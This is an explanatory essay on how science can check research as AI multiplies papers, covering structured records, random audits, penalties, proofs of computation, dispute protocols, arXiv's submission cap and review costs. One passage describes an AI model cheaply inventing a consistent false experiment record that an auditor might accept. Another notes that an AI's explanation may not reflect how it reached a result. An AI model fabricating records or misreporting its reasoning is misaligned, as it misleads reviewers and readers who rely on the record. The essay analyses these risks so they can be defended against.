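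Zeng and colleagues think AI systems that work on a project for months will increasingly flag anomalies and suggest questions themselves. A funder might then choose from ten proposals that an AI system had selected from thousands. A person would still make the final decision, which might take an hour, but would never see most of the proposals.

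## Designing results so that they are cheaper to check

An author can do extra work on a result so that other people can check it with less work. For example, the author might publish a structured record of the argument and experiments, agree to random audits with penalties for fabrication, or supply a proof that a computer ran the program in the paper. The extra work can be almost nothing or 10,000 times the original computation.

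### Recording the argument and the experiments

Ma proposes mapping an argument as a "blueprint", a graph in which labelled arrows connect claims, evidence and assumptions. In a blueprint of the invented X-ray paper, one "supports" arrow leads to the central claim from the accuracy results, and another from the assumption that no patient appears in both the training and the test images. A reviewer who suspects that the program recognises the hospital's scanner can attach a "risk" to the claim, and the author then has to answer it or revise the claim.

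A program runs about a dozen simple checks on the graph. It flags a claim that the author has marked as supported if nothing supports it, but it can't assess whether the evidence is good. Ma took the idea from a tool for planning long proofs in Lean, which lets many people work on separate parts of a proof. Reviewers could divide up a paper in the same way, with one checking the statistics while another looks up a citation.

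A badly drawn graph can hide the hardest part of an argument inside a single box. The saving is also unproven. Ma calls it a hypothesis and suggests timing authors and reviewers to test it. He argues that earlier forms of structured publishing stalled because authors did the work and got little in return, and that AI agents can now do much of that work. But an agent that draws the graph from a finished paper may add plausible links that the author never intended.

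*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record called the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a set of linked files for AI agents to use. The files contain the claims and reasoning, the code with its settings, the raw output, and a history of what the researchers tried. If the X-ray researchers had trained the program twelve times and reported only the best run, the history would list all twelve.

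Researchers who work with a coding agent don't have to write this record themselves. At the end of each session, the agent extracts the decisions, experiments and dead ends from the conversation. Liu and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible. An agent can also compile a record from an older paper and its code, but it cannot restore details missing from both. Such gaps are common. Experts listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them.

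To test the format, Liu and colleagues gave some agents these records and gave others an ordinary paper with any available code. The agents answered 450 questions and attempted 150 reproduction tasks from 15 papers.

| Test | Paper and code | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about results and methods | 80.8% | 95.6% |
| Questions about detailed settings | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Questions about failed attempts | 15.7% | 81.4% |
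| All questions | 72.4% | 93.7% |
| Reproduction tasks, weighted by difficulty | 57.4% | 64.4% |

Much of this gain comes from extra information rather than the format. The records drew on expert checklists and transcripts of failed runs, which the other agents did not receive. A fairer comparison uses the 230 questions that agents could answer from published papers, where accuracy rose from 89.8% to 96.7%. Agents also used slightly more tokens with the records, about 114,000 per question compared with 109,000 without them.

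Both groups had the same token budget in the reproduction tasks, so the roughly 12% relative increase in success rate lowers the checker's cost per successful reproduction. If success in *RECLAIM* rose by the same proportion, the cost of a confirmed reproduction would fall from $66 to about $59.

### Inventing a record

A structured record gives an automated auditor more to compare. Liu and colleagues planted five errors in each of 23 records, and their AI auditor found 95 of the 115 (82.6%). It caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment. But it found only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a non-existent claim, although a simple program could find these by comparing two lists. Its scoring was also lenient. For 17 of the records, it rounded its average score up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance.

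A dishonest author would be unlikely to cite an experiment that isn't in the record. An AI model could invent a record of the experiment, with settings, logs and a few failed attempts for realism. At $10 per million output tokens, 100,000 tokens of invented logs would cost $1, so a false record can be as cheap to generate as a false paper. The auditor reads the record without running any code, and might well accept a consistent false record. Ma concedes that people could invent blueprints too, and claims only that explicit links make some inconsistencies easier to find.

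Somebody usually has to run the experiments to expose a fabricated result that is internally consistent. In the review process that Liu and colleagues propose, an agent repeats the central experiments on a small scale without seeing the reported numbers, so it can't copy them. Checking the structure of a record takes seconds and auditing its argument takes minutes, but these re-runs take hours or days.

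### Checking a random sample

A checker who can't afford to repeat every experiment can test a random sample. Let f be the share of results that are bad. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a good result, so the chance that k checks all miss the bad ones is (1 − f)^k. Therefore

chance of finding at least one bad result = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of results that are bad (f) | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
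|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Sampling is especially useful for large collections, because the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the collection. If a tenth of the results in an archive are bad, 29 checks will probably reveal a problem whether the archive holds 1,000 results or a million. The formula assumes that checks catch every bad result they examine. If they catch only 60% of them, the effective f falls from 10% to 6%, and the checker needs 49 checks instead of 29.

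Sampling works badly when one error is enough to ruin a paper. Suppose the X-ray paper reports forty results, and the only wrong one is the comparison on which its central claim depends. Five random checks have a 12.5% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the checker has to test 38 of the forty, which saves almost no work. A mathematical proof with forty steps has the same problem, since one false step can invalidate it.

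A checker can improve the odds of catching a false result by choosing which claims to test. A structured record shows which claims support many others, and Liu and colleagues propose re-running those first. But an author who can predict the choice could do those experiments properly and invent the rest, so it makes sense to test the central result every time and pick a few others at random. The author also has to publish the whole record before the checker picks, because otherwise the author could fix only the chosen results.

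### Deterring fabrication with penalties

The risk of a penalty may discourage authors from fabricating a result, even if audits will probably miss it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. Suppose inventing a result saves an author $1,000 of experiments, and an audit of the paper always exposes the invention. If auditors examine 5% of papers, the author expects to lose 5% of the penalty, so fabrication stops paying once the penalty exceeds $20,000. If they examine 1%, the penalty has to exceed $100,000.

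Becker points out that catching offenders uses up resources, while a fine mostly transfers money from one person to another. In his model, a funder could cut audits by four fifths, make the penalty five times as large and get the same deterrence at lower cost. The deterrence stays exactly the same only if authors are indifferent to risk. A rarer, heavier penalty deters people more if they dislike risk and less if they enjoy it. Becker cites the common belief among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in his model implies that offenders enjoy risk. He also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is harsh. A university might likewise hesitate to punish a researcher over one table if the penalty would end their career.

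False alarms raise the necessary penalty, because honest authors sometimes pay it too. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, allow for this in a system that checks AI computations run on other people's hardware. Their reasoning, adapted to papers, gives

penalty > G / [a × (d − e)]

where G is the gain from cheating, a is the share of papers audited, d is the detection rate and e is the share of honest papers that the audit wrongly condemns. For the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues supplied with logs and code, d was about 78% and e about 30%. With a 5% audit rate and a gain of $1,000, the penalty would have to exceed about $41,700. An honest author would then expect to lose $625 per paper. An expert would have to confirm each flag before anyone imposed a penalty.

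A penalty also works only on someone who can pay it. Yao and colleagues require a deposit in advance, which a journal could collect alongside a submission fee. A ban from the journal would do little to deter someone who can submit under another name. Penalties can't deter mistakes that authors don't know about, although they may encourage more care.

In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 competing laboratories with and without audits. Laboratories that took less care published more, and those that published most were more likely to produce new laboratories with the same habits. Without audits, quality collapsed in 99.8% of the simulations. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented the collapse in 95% of simulations.

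That success depends on assuming that audited laboratories, and others connected with them, take more care afterwards. Without that extra care, and at a slightly lower audit rate, audits prevented the collapse in only 0.4% of the simulations. They also failed when laboratories were careless from the start, which Barnett and colleagues think may be the case today. Closing laboratories with poor results made the audits less effective. This last result doesn't refute Becker, because the possibility of a penalty has no effect on how much care the simulated laboratories take.

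Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. That is about $8,700 per audited paper, or a month of an auditor's salary. But they say they assumed one month for every ten papers, which would reduce the cost to about $17 per published paper, or $1.6 million a year.

### Proving that a program ran

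When a result comes from a computer program, the author can supply a cryptographic proof that the program produced it. Someone with an ordinary computer can then use the proof to confirm a calculation that needed a much larger computer.

1. The author publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights. The author can't swap the model for another one later, because the weights would no longer match the code.
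2. Software translates the program into a long list of equations. They all hold only if the computer carried out every step correctly.
3. The software represents the numbers in the calculation as polynomials, which are formulas that can be drawn as curves. The checker picks random points and asks for the values of the curves there.
4. The checker tests whether those values satisfy the equations and match the commitment.

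Checking a few random points is enough because two different curves can meet in only a few places. Two straight lines cross at most once, and two curves of degree 100 meet at most 100 times. The checker chooses from an enormous set of points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail the check. A random sample can easily miss one wrong result among forty, but in this kind of proof a single wrong number changes the curve almost everywhere.

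Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) reports that translating a neural network into equations often multiplies the work by 1,000 to 10,000. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the zkLLM system needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Each pass produces one token, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. At *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,500 on one GPU.

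Some newer methods reduce the wait or the work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the job, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reveals the values along one path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation. Recording the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking the path takes 12 milliseconds. For a similar model, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. Checking one path is closer to a spot check than to a full proof, so it presumably gives a weaker guarantee.

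Training is even harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs 882 seconds to prove each step for a network with only 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how well the finished model performs. The author commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the author can't tune the model to the test. The author then proves the model's score on that material. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, and the auditor can check it in less than half a second. These times are for one passage of 512 tokens, so a test with 1,000 such passages might take about 14 hours and cost $50. The researchers estimated the times by adding up separate measurements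 of the main operations on artificial data.

A similar proof for the X-ray program would let an auditor test the program on images from other hospitals without seeing its weights. The proof would not show that the new training method caused the improvement, because it would not cover the training.

### Letting rivals find the disputed step

A checker can avoid most of the computation a cryptographic proof requires by asking two parties to run the same program. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work in the 1980s on a checker with little computing power who relies on competing parties, at least one of them honest. Such methods are simpler and much more efficient than those that rely on one untrusted party. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training AI models.

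1. Each party trains the model from the same starting point and saves 100 checkpoints. It sends the referee a short code calculated from each checkpoint.
2. If the final codes match, the referee accepts the result. If they differ, the referee looks for the first checkpoint at which the parties disagree.
3. Both parties repeat only the 10,000 steps before that checkpoint, saving 100 new checkpoints. Another round narrows the dispute from 100 steps to one.
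4. The parties compare the operations within that step, such as individual matrix multiplications. The referee repeats the first operation on which they disagree and sees who is wrong.

The last operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Repeating the disputed stretches adds only about 1% to each party's work.

The main expense is the second full run. Honest parties can also get slightly different results, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. Arun and colleagues make the chips add in a fixed order, which increased the training time of a one-billion-parameter model by 67% on one type of GPU and 374% on another. With the smaller increase, two runs cost about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run, or about $36,000 for *Athanor*, which used $10,800 of GPU time. A cryptographic proof at 10,000 times the original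 cost would cost $108 million.

An ordinary re-run of *Athanor*'s experiments would cost $10,800. The dispute method adds about $25,000 to the cost of the original run, so it saves money only if at least three checkers would otherwise re-run all the experiments. It is more attractive when the people who need the answer could not afford a re-run.

Yao and colleagues reduce the extra computation further by accepting rounding differences within measured limits. In tests on trained models, their system added 0.3% to the running time and raised no disputes over honest results. A second party repeats the calculation only if it challenges the result or the system selects the result for audit. If 5% of calculations were repeated, average computation would rise by about 5%, but the other 95% of results would depend on the threat of a penalty. Both systems can fail if the parties collude. In Verde,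 the referee has nothing to investigate if two parties submit the same wrong answer.

All these methods prove only that the program ran, not that the experiment was sound. Like re-execution, they would not catch an X-ray program whose training and test images include some of the same patients, or a paper that reports only the best of twelve runs. They also cannot show that the images are real, because they take the image files as given.

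### Which part of the bill each method removes

Suppose a funder wants to check 1,000 papers, and each needs $2,160 of expert reviews and $100 of computing to re-run its experiments, for a total of $2.26 million. The table ranks the methods by how much they would reduce that total, excluding the cost to authors. Nobody has measured how much of the reviewers' time structured records save, so the table uses an assumed saving of one third.

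| Rank | Method | What the funder no longer pays for | Remaining bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random audits of 5% of papers | All checks on the other 95% | $113,000 |
| 2 | Structured records | Expert time spent finding claims and evidence | $1.54 million |
| 3 | Proofs of computation | Re-running the programs | $2.16 million |

The ranking would be different for other kinds of research. If the result came from a $24 million training run, nearly all of the cost would be computing, and the dispute method could save a checker more than a better record would. If the experiments used mice, a proof of computation could cover only the data analysis, and a checker would still need mice even with a better record.

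Random audits come first in the table because the funder accepts 950 papers without checking them. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to keep the general standard high. But a doctor deciding whether to use the X-ray program needs to know whether one particular paper is right, and the chance that it was audited is little help.

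## When papers multiply faster than the capacity to check them

In 2025, submissions grew by about 20% at one of the largest scientific publishers and by more than 30% at another. Meanwhile, researchers are accepting a shrinking share of invitations to review papers. Economists who model this mismatch find that when papers become easier to produce, editors have more of them to handle and also find it harder to tell which ones deserve an expert's time.

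### The capacity condition

Peer review can keep up only if

N × h ≤ H

where N is the number of papers submitted in a year, h is the hours of expert time needed to check each one, and H is the hours that experts supply. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers that need 12 hours each, but its reviewers supply 9,000 hours instead of 12,000. It can reject 250 papers unread, cut every check to nine hours, or let 250 papers wait until the following year.

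Achim collects recent figures for N.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | Over 4.2 million | About 20% |
| Springer Nature | Under 2.4 million (implied) | 3.1 million | Over 30% |
| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14.3% |

For comparison, he cites an estimate that scientific publications grew by 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. If the two publishers send half of all submissions to two reviewers, who spend six hours each, the average submission takes six hours of reviewing. The publishers would then have needed about 8.5 million more reviewer hours in 2025 than in 2024, or a year of full-time work from roughly 4,700 people.

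Reviews have become harder to obtain. In data from one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, so an editor now has to send four or five invitations per review instead of two or three. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the total number accepted did not fall. Reviewers were probably doing as much work as before, but demand for reviews had grown faster. The decline in acceptance began long before chatbots. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

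If submissions grow by 20% a year and reviewer hours by 5%, reviewing time per paper falls by an eighth each year and halves in about five years. Hasty reviewing may then attract more weak papers, a feedback loop that Achim attributes to a model by Bergstrom and Gross.

### arXiv's growth and its cap

arXiv publishes monthly counts, which makes the recent growth easier to date. In the study that he timed himself writing with an AI agent, Contaldi found that submissions grew by about 9% a year for three decades and have accelerated twice since the pandemic. The first acceleration, in mid-2022, came from the boom in AI research, and fields outside computer science kept growing at about 8% a year. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released models that could work for long periods by themselves. This time the extra papers were mostly in other fields.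 Mathematics submissions more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

Contaldi thinks agents help most in fields where researchers can do a whole project at a desk. In particle physics, for example, growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. This evidence is circumstantial, because submission counts don't show who used an agent. In the one survey he cites, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent. The counts also don't measure the quality of the extra papers.

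On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, including rejected ones. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Moderators also hold suspicious papers for closer review, and arXiv's Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of such cases has risen even faster than the rejection rate.

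In October arXiv nevertheless received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays, but the total might have been higher without the cap. Contaldi had expected a small effect because about two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from a larger number of authors. In September, only 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author who appeared on three or more papers that month. The cap could have blocked at most that share, and probably less, because co-authors can submit from separate accounts.

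### Production cost as a filter

Boboris writes that before AI, there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. The cost of writing a paper also affected who bothered to write one. Suppose, with invented figures, that publication is worth $10,000 to an author, and that a journal accepts half of strong papers and 5% of weak ones. Submitting a strong paper is then worth $5,000 on average, and submitting a weak one is worth $500. If a paper costs $4,000 to write, only strong papers are worth writing, but if it costs $140, weak ones are too.

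If 100 authors can write a strong paper and 900 can write only a weak one, the fall in cost raises submissions from 100 to 1,000. Three reviews of a paper cost $2,160, so the total cost of review rises from $216,000 to $2.16 million. The journal used to publish 50 strong papers and now publishes the same 50 plus 45 weak ones, even though its reviewers are as accurate as before.

The difficulty of producing a polished paper used to keep out some good work along with the bad. It was harder for authors who write in a second language, and *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) cites evidence that output has grown fastest among them. Some of the new submissions are therefore good papers that would once have been kept out.

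Like journal editors, moderators can no longer judge papers by how well they are written. The research institute Data & Society reports that people who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day now face fluent papers whose lack of substance shows only on a careful reading. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, warns in a passage quoted by the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) that even skimming the full text often isn't enough. Fourie describes a similar change in hiring, where employers on a large freelancing platform stopped paying extra for well-written applications once language models arrived.

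*Flooded Zones Part 1* compares the flood of papers to a denial-of-service attack, in which sending a request takes the attacker less work than answering it takes the victim. Engineers can defend a system by requiring the sender to do more work than the recipient. A paper that costs $140 to write and $2,160 to review does not meet that requirement, since reviewing it costs about 15 times as much as writing it.

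### Why reviewers might withdraw

In Achim's model, making research easier to produce could reduce the amount of verified knowledge even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a project's scope, meaning how broad and ambitious it is. The editor decides how deeply to review a project based on its scope, and researchers want deep review because it establishes the value of their work.

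Strong researchers choose broad projects and weak researchers choose narrow ones, and the two types of project are reviewed differently. Suppose a weak researcher would gain $3,000 from the review given to broad projects, but broadening the project would cost $4,000. The researcher keeps the narrow project, so scope remains a useful sign of quality. If AI reduces the cost of broadening to $400, the weak researcher can profit by imitating the strong one.

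The editor has two main ways to respond, and both reduce how much knowledge reviewers establish per hour. One is to demand even broader projects from strong researchers. For broadening to cost the weak researcher at least $3,000 again at the new prices, projects would need about 7.5 times as much extra material, all of which reviewers would have to check. The other is to make imitation less rewarding by reviewing strong work less deeply and weak work more deeply than would be best for science.

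Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they offer fewer hours when each hour achieves less. This reduction in hours makes the original loss larger. In one version of the model, it multiplies a small loss by 2 / (2 − e), where e is the percentage gain in verified knowledge from 1% more reviewer time. If e is 0.5, a loss of 3% becomes 4%.

The result reverses when the editor can observe quality directly. Weak researchers then gain nothing by imitating strong ones, and easier production makes research worthwhile for more people. Verified knowledge and reviewer time both rise or stay level. In Achim's model, the bottleneck therefore arises because the editor can't observe quality, so a reliable early sign of quality could help more than extra reviewers.

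It is unclear how far this result applies to real journals. The decline begins only once the cost of producing papers falls below a threshold, which Achim does not estimate. It can also stop if the editor no longer tries to separate strong researchers from weak ones. More importantly, he assumes that technology makes papers cheaper to produce without changing the cost of reviewing them. When reviewing costs also fall in his model, verified knowledge and reviewer time rise or stay level, so the net effect of AI depends on which cost falls faster. Even if verified knowledge declines, society could be better off because research would cost less to produce.

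### What a journal's approval is worth

Fourie asks what a journal should do with the papers its reviewers cannot read. In his example, reviewers read a quarter of submissions and judge that quarter perfectly. The journal can reject the rest unread or give them to an AI tool that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Readers see only whether the journal approved a paper. The value of approval is the share of approved papers that are good minus the share of unapproved papers that are good.

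| Good papers among submissions | What happens to unread papers | Good papers among the approved | Good papers among the unapproved | Value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rejected | 100% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 20% | Screened by AI | 58% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 60% | Rejected | 100% | 53% | 0.47 |
| 60% | Screened by AI | 89% | 25% | 0.64 |

Rejecting unread papers always leaves a higher share of good papers among those approved than screening does. But when most submissions are good, it also turns away so many good papers that lacking approval hardly counts against a paper, so screening makes approval more valuable. Rejection becomes the better way to protect the value of approval when fewer than 41% of submissions are good, which a flood of weak papers could bring about. This value measures the benefit to authors, not science. If 20% of submissions are good, a journal that receives 1,000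 papers and rejects the unread ones turns away 150 of its 200 good papers.

Authors can also run the AI tool themselves and fix whatever it flags. If this is easy enough, every paper passes and the tool no longer separates good papers from bad ones. Fourie assumes that such fixes do not improve the paper's real contribution. That is reasonable for adding a missing statement or reformatting a table, but an author who repairs a false theorem after an AI check has made the paper better.

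A paper can also pass every technical check and still not be worth publishing. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies. In blinded comparisons, the studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

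If a journal approves too many such papers, its reputation can collapse suddenly. In the invented journal, 45 of the 95 published papers are weak, so readers who cannot tell weak papers from strong ones would value publication about half as much as before. Some strong authors may then stop submitting, which raises the share of weak papers and drives more of them away. Bichler and Gopal show that once a journal approves more than a certain amount of junk, participation by good authors has no stable level.

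### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues expect that, across the economy, human capacity to check work will become the scarce input as AI makes work cheap to produce. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, summarises two reasons why this capacity may not keep up. AI checkers may repeat the mistakes of the systems they check, and AI that takes over entry-level jobs may reduce the supply of future experts, because people learn to check work by doing it as juniors.

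There are hints of the second problem in science. Contaldi found that single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, compared with 33% for papers with several authors. Established researchers may be finishing projects they would once have shared with students, although the data don't record anyone's career stage. If students get less practice, H in the capacity condition could eventually shrink.

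Achim presents his model as a formal version of this argument for science. But he shows that when quality is observable, scarce reviewer time alone does not make verified knowledge fall as production gets easier.

### Will the gap grow 250- to 30,000-fold?

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) suggests that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow roughly 250- to 30,000-fold within five years. The forecast uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the longest tasks AI agents can complete half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, had doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Five years allow about 8 doublings at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one, or increases of 256-fold (2⁸) and 32,768-fold (2¹⁵). These figures give the forecast's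 range, provided human checking capacity stays constant.

An agent that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily produce more papers. If the longest task it can complete grows from one hour of human work to 256 hours, or about six working weeks, it may produce one substantial paper rather than 256 short ones.

arXiv's counts provide a rough test. At Mo's rates of doubling, task length would have grown 11- to 64-fold between September 2024 and September 2026, but submissions only doubled. Even if mathematics papers kept multiplying for five years as fast as they did in the past year, there would be about 39 times as many. Agents also produce results that nobody submits, so papers may understate the growth in output, but a 250-fold increase would still be a sharp break from the record so far.

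The assumption that checking capacity stays constant is also doubtful, because agents that can do longer research tasks can do longer checking tasks. AI systems have already reviewed nearly 23,000 conference papers in a day and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. If agents do 90% of the work of checking a paper, the same experts can handle ten times as many papers.

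Mo's concern still applies to any step that a person must do for every paper. If a paper takes 12 hours of expert time today, experts facing 250 times as many papers could spend less than three minutes on each. With 30,000 times as many, they would have about a second and a half. Taking responsibility for the result may be one such step. Mo points out that a human scientist can answer questions and has a reputation to lose, whereas an agent faces no consequences for a wrong answer, and its explanation may not describe how it reached the result. The same problems apply to an AI that checks papers.

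Mo offers the forecast as a simple extrapolation and proposes reforms that would prevent it from coming true. Agents would record their work automatically, and review would have three tiers. Every result would get automated checks, people would inspect a random sample and anything suspicious, and only high-stakes claims would get a full review. Suppose people inspect 10% of papers for an hour each and give another 1% a full 12-hour review. Experts would then spend about 13 minutes per paper on average. In the same number of hours, they could cover about 55 times as many papers as if they fully reviewed every one, though 89% of the papers would get only automated checks.

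### Who pays for the remedies

In the invented journal, the author of a weak paper expects to gain $360 after writing costs, so a submission fee above $360 would make submitting it unprofitable. Few real fees are that high. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 economics journals charged a fee in July 2026, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee among those that charge is $143, according to Achim. Some finance journals charge more, including the *Journal of Financial Economics* at $850 and the *Journal of Finance* at $462 (*The Revenue of Finance Journals*, 2025).

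A fee at one journal may send weak papers to a cheaper one. Fourie shows that fees reduce the total demand for referees only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that use fewer reports. A flat fee is also a heavier burden for a student without a grant than for a well-funded laboratory. In Achim's model, a flat fee affects who submits but does not discourage weak researchers from choosing broad projects. A fee that rises with a project's scope could discourage them, if journals could measure scope fairly.

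Quotas instead burden prolific authors and their readers. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap lets volunteer moderators' time limit how much science enters the record each month. Someone who uses agents to obtain five sound results in a month has to combine them or hold back three, while someone with two worthless papers can submit both. The cap might still improve the average paper if authors respond by submitting their best work.

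arXiv also imposes a one-year ban on authors who submit AI-generated text with clear signs that they never checked it, such as invented references. This puts the cost on careless authors, but somebody has to find the evidence first. Research integrity experts doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

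Journals could pay reviewers, who currently do most of the work of checking papers. At six hours per submission and $120 an hour, Elsevier's 4.2 million submissions would cost about $3 billion a year. Passing this cost on to researchers would also discourage weak submissions, because nobody would pay $2,160 for reviews of a paper when submitting it is worth only $500. Achim finds that making papers easier to produce is beneficial overall in an ideal market where researchers buy reviewers' time. Real payments are harder to design, since paying by the hour or by the report does not reward careful work. Fourie adds that many referees give their time for reasons that money does not easily change, so higher pay might not buy many more hours.

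Automated first screening costs the journal least, with the AI reviews at AAAI-26 costing under a dollar per paper, but its false alarms hurt authors whose papers are sound unless experts spend time resolving them. In Achim's model, early information about quality helps the editor and encourages reviewers to contribute, but only if authors cannot manipulate it. Journals may soon find out how much manipulation matters, because Refine, the review service that Litvak tested, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers in August 2026.

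Screening for errors still leaves people to judge the papers that are valid but unimportant. Suppose 300 of the invented journal's 900 weak papers contain serious errors and the other 600 are valid but add little. A tool that catches 70% of the flawed papers removes 210 of the 1,000 submissions and saves about $454,000 in reviewing costs. A tool that recognised 70% of the unimportant papers would save twice as much. But authors are more likely to dispute a judgment about importance than a demonstrated error, and Bichler and Gopal argue that journals need people who are accountable for such decisions.
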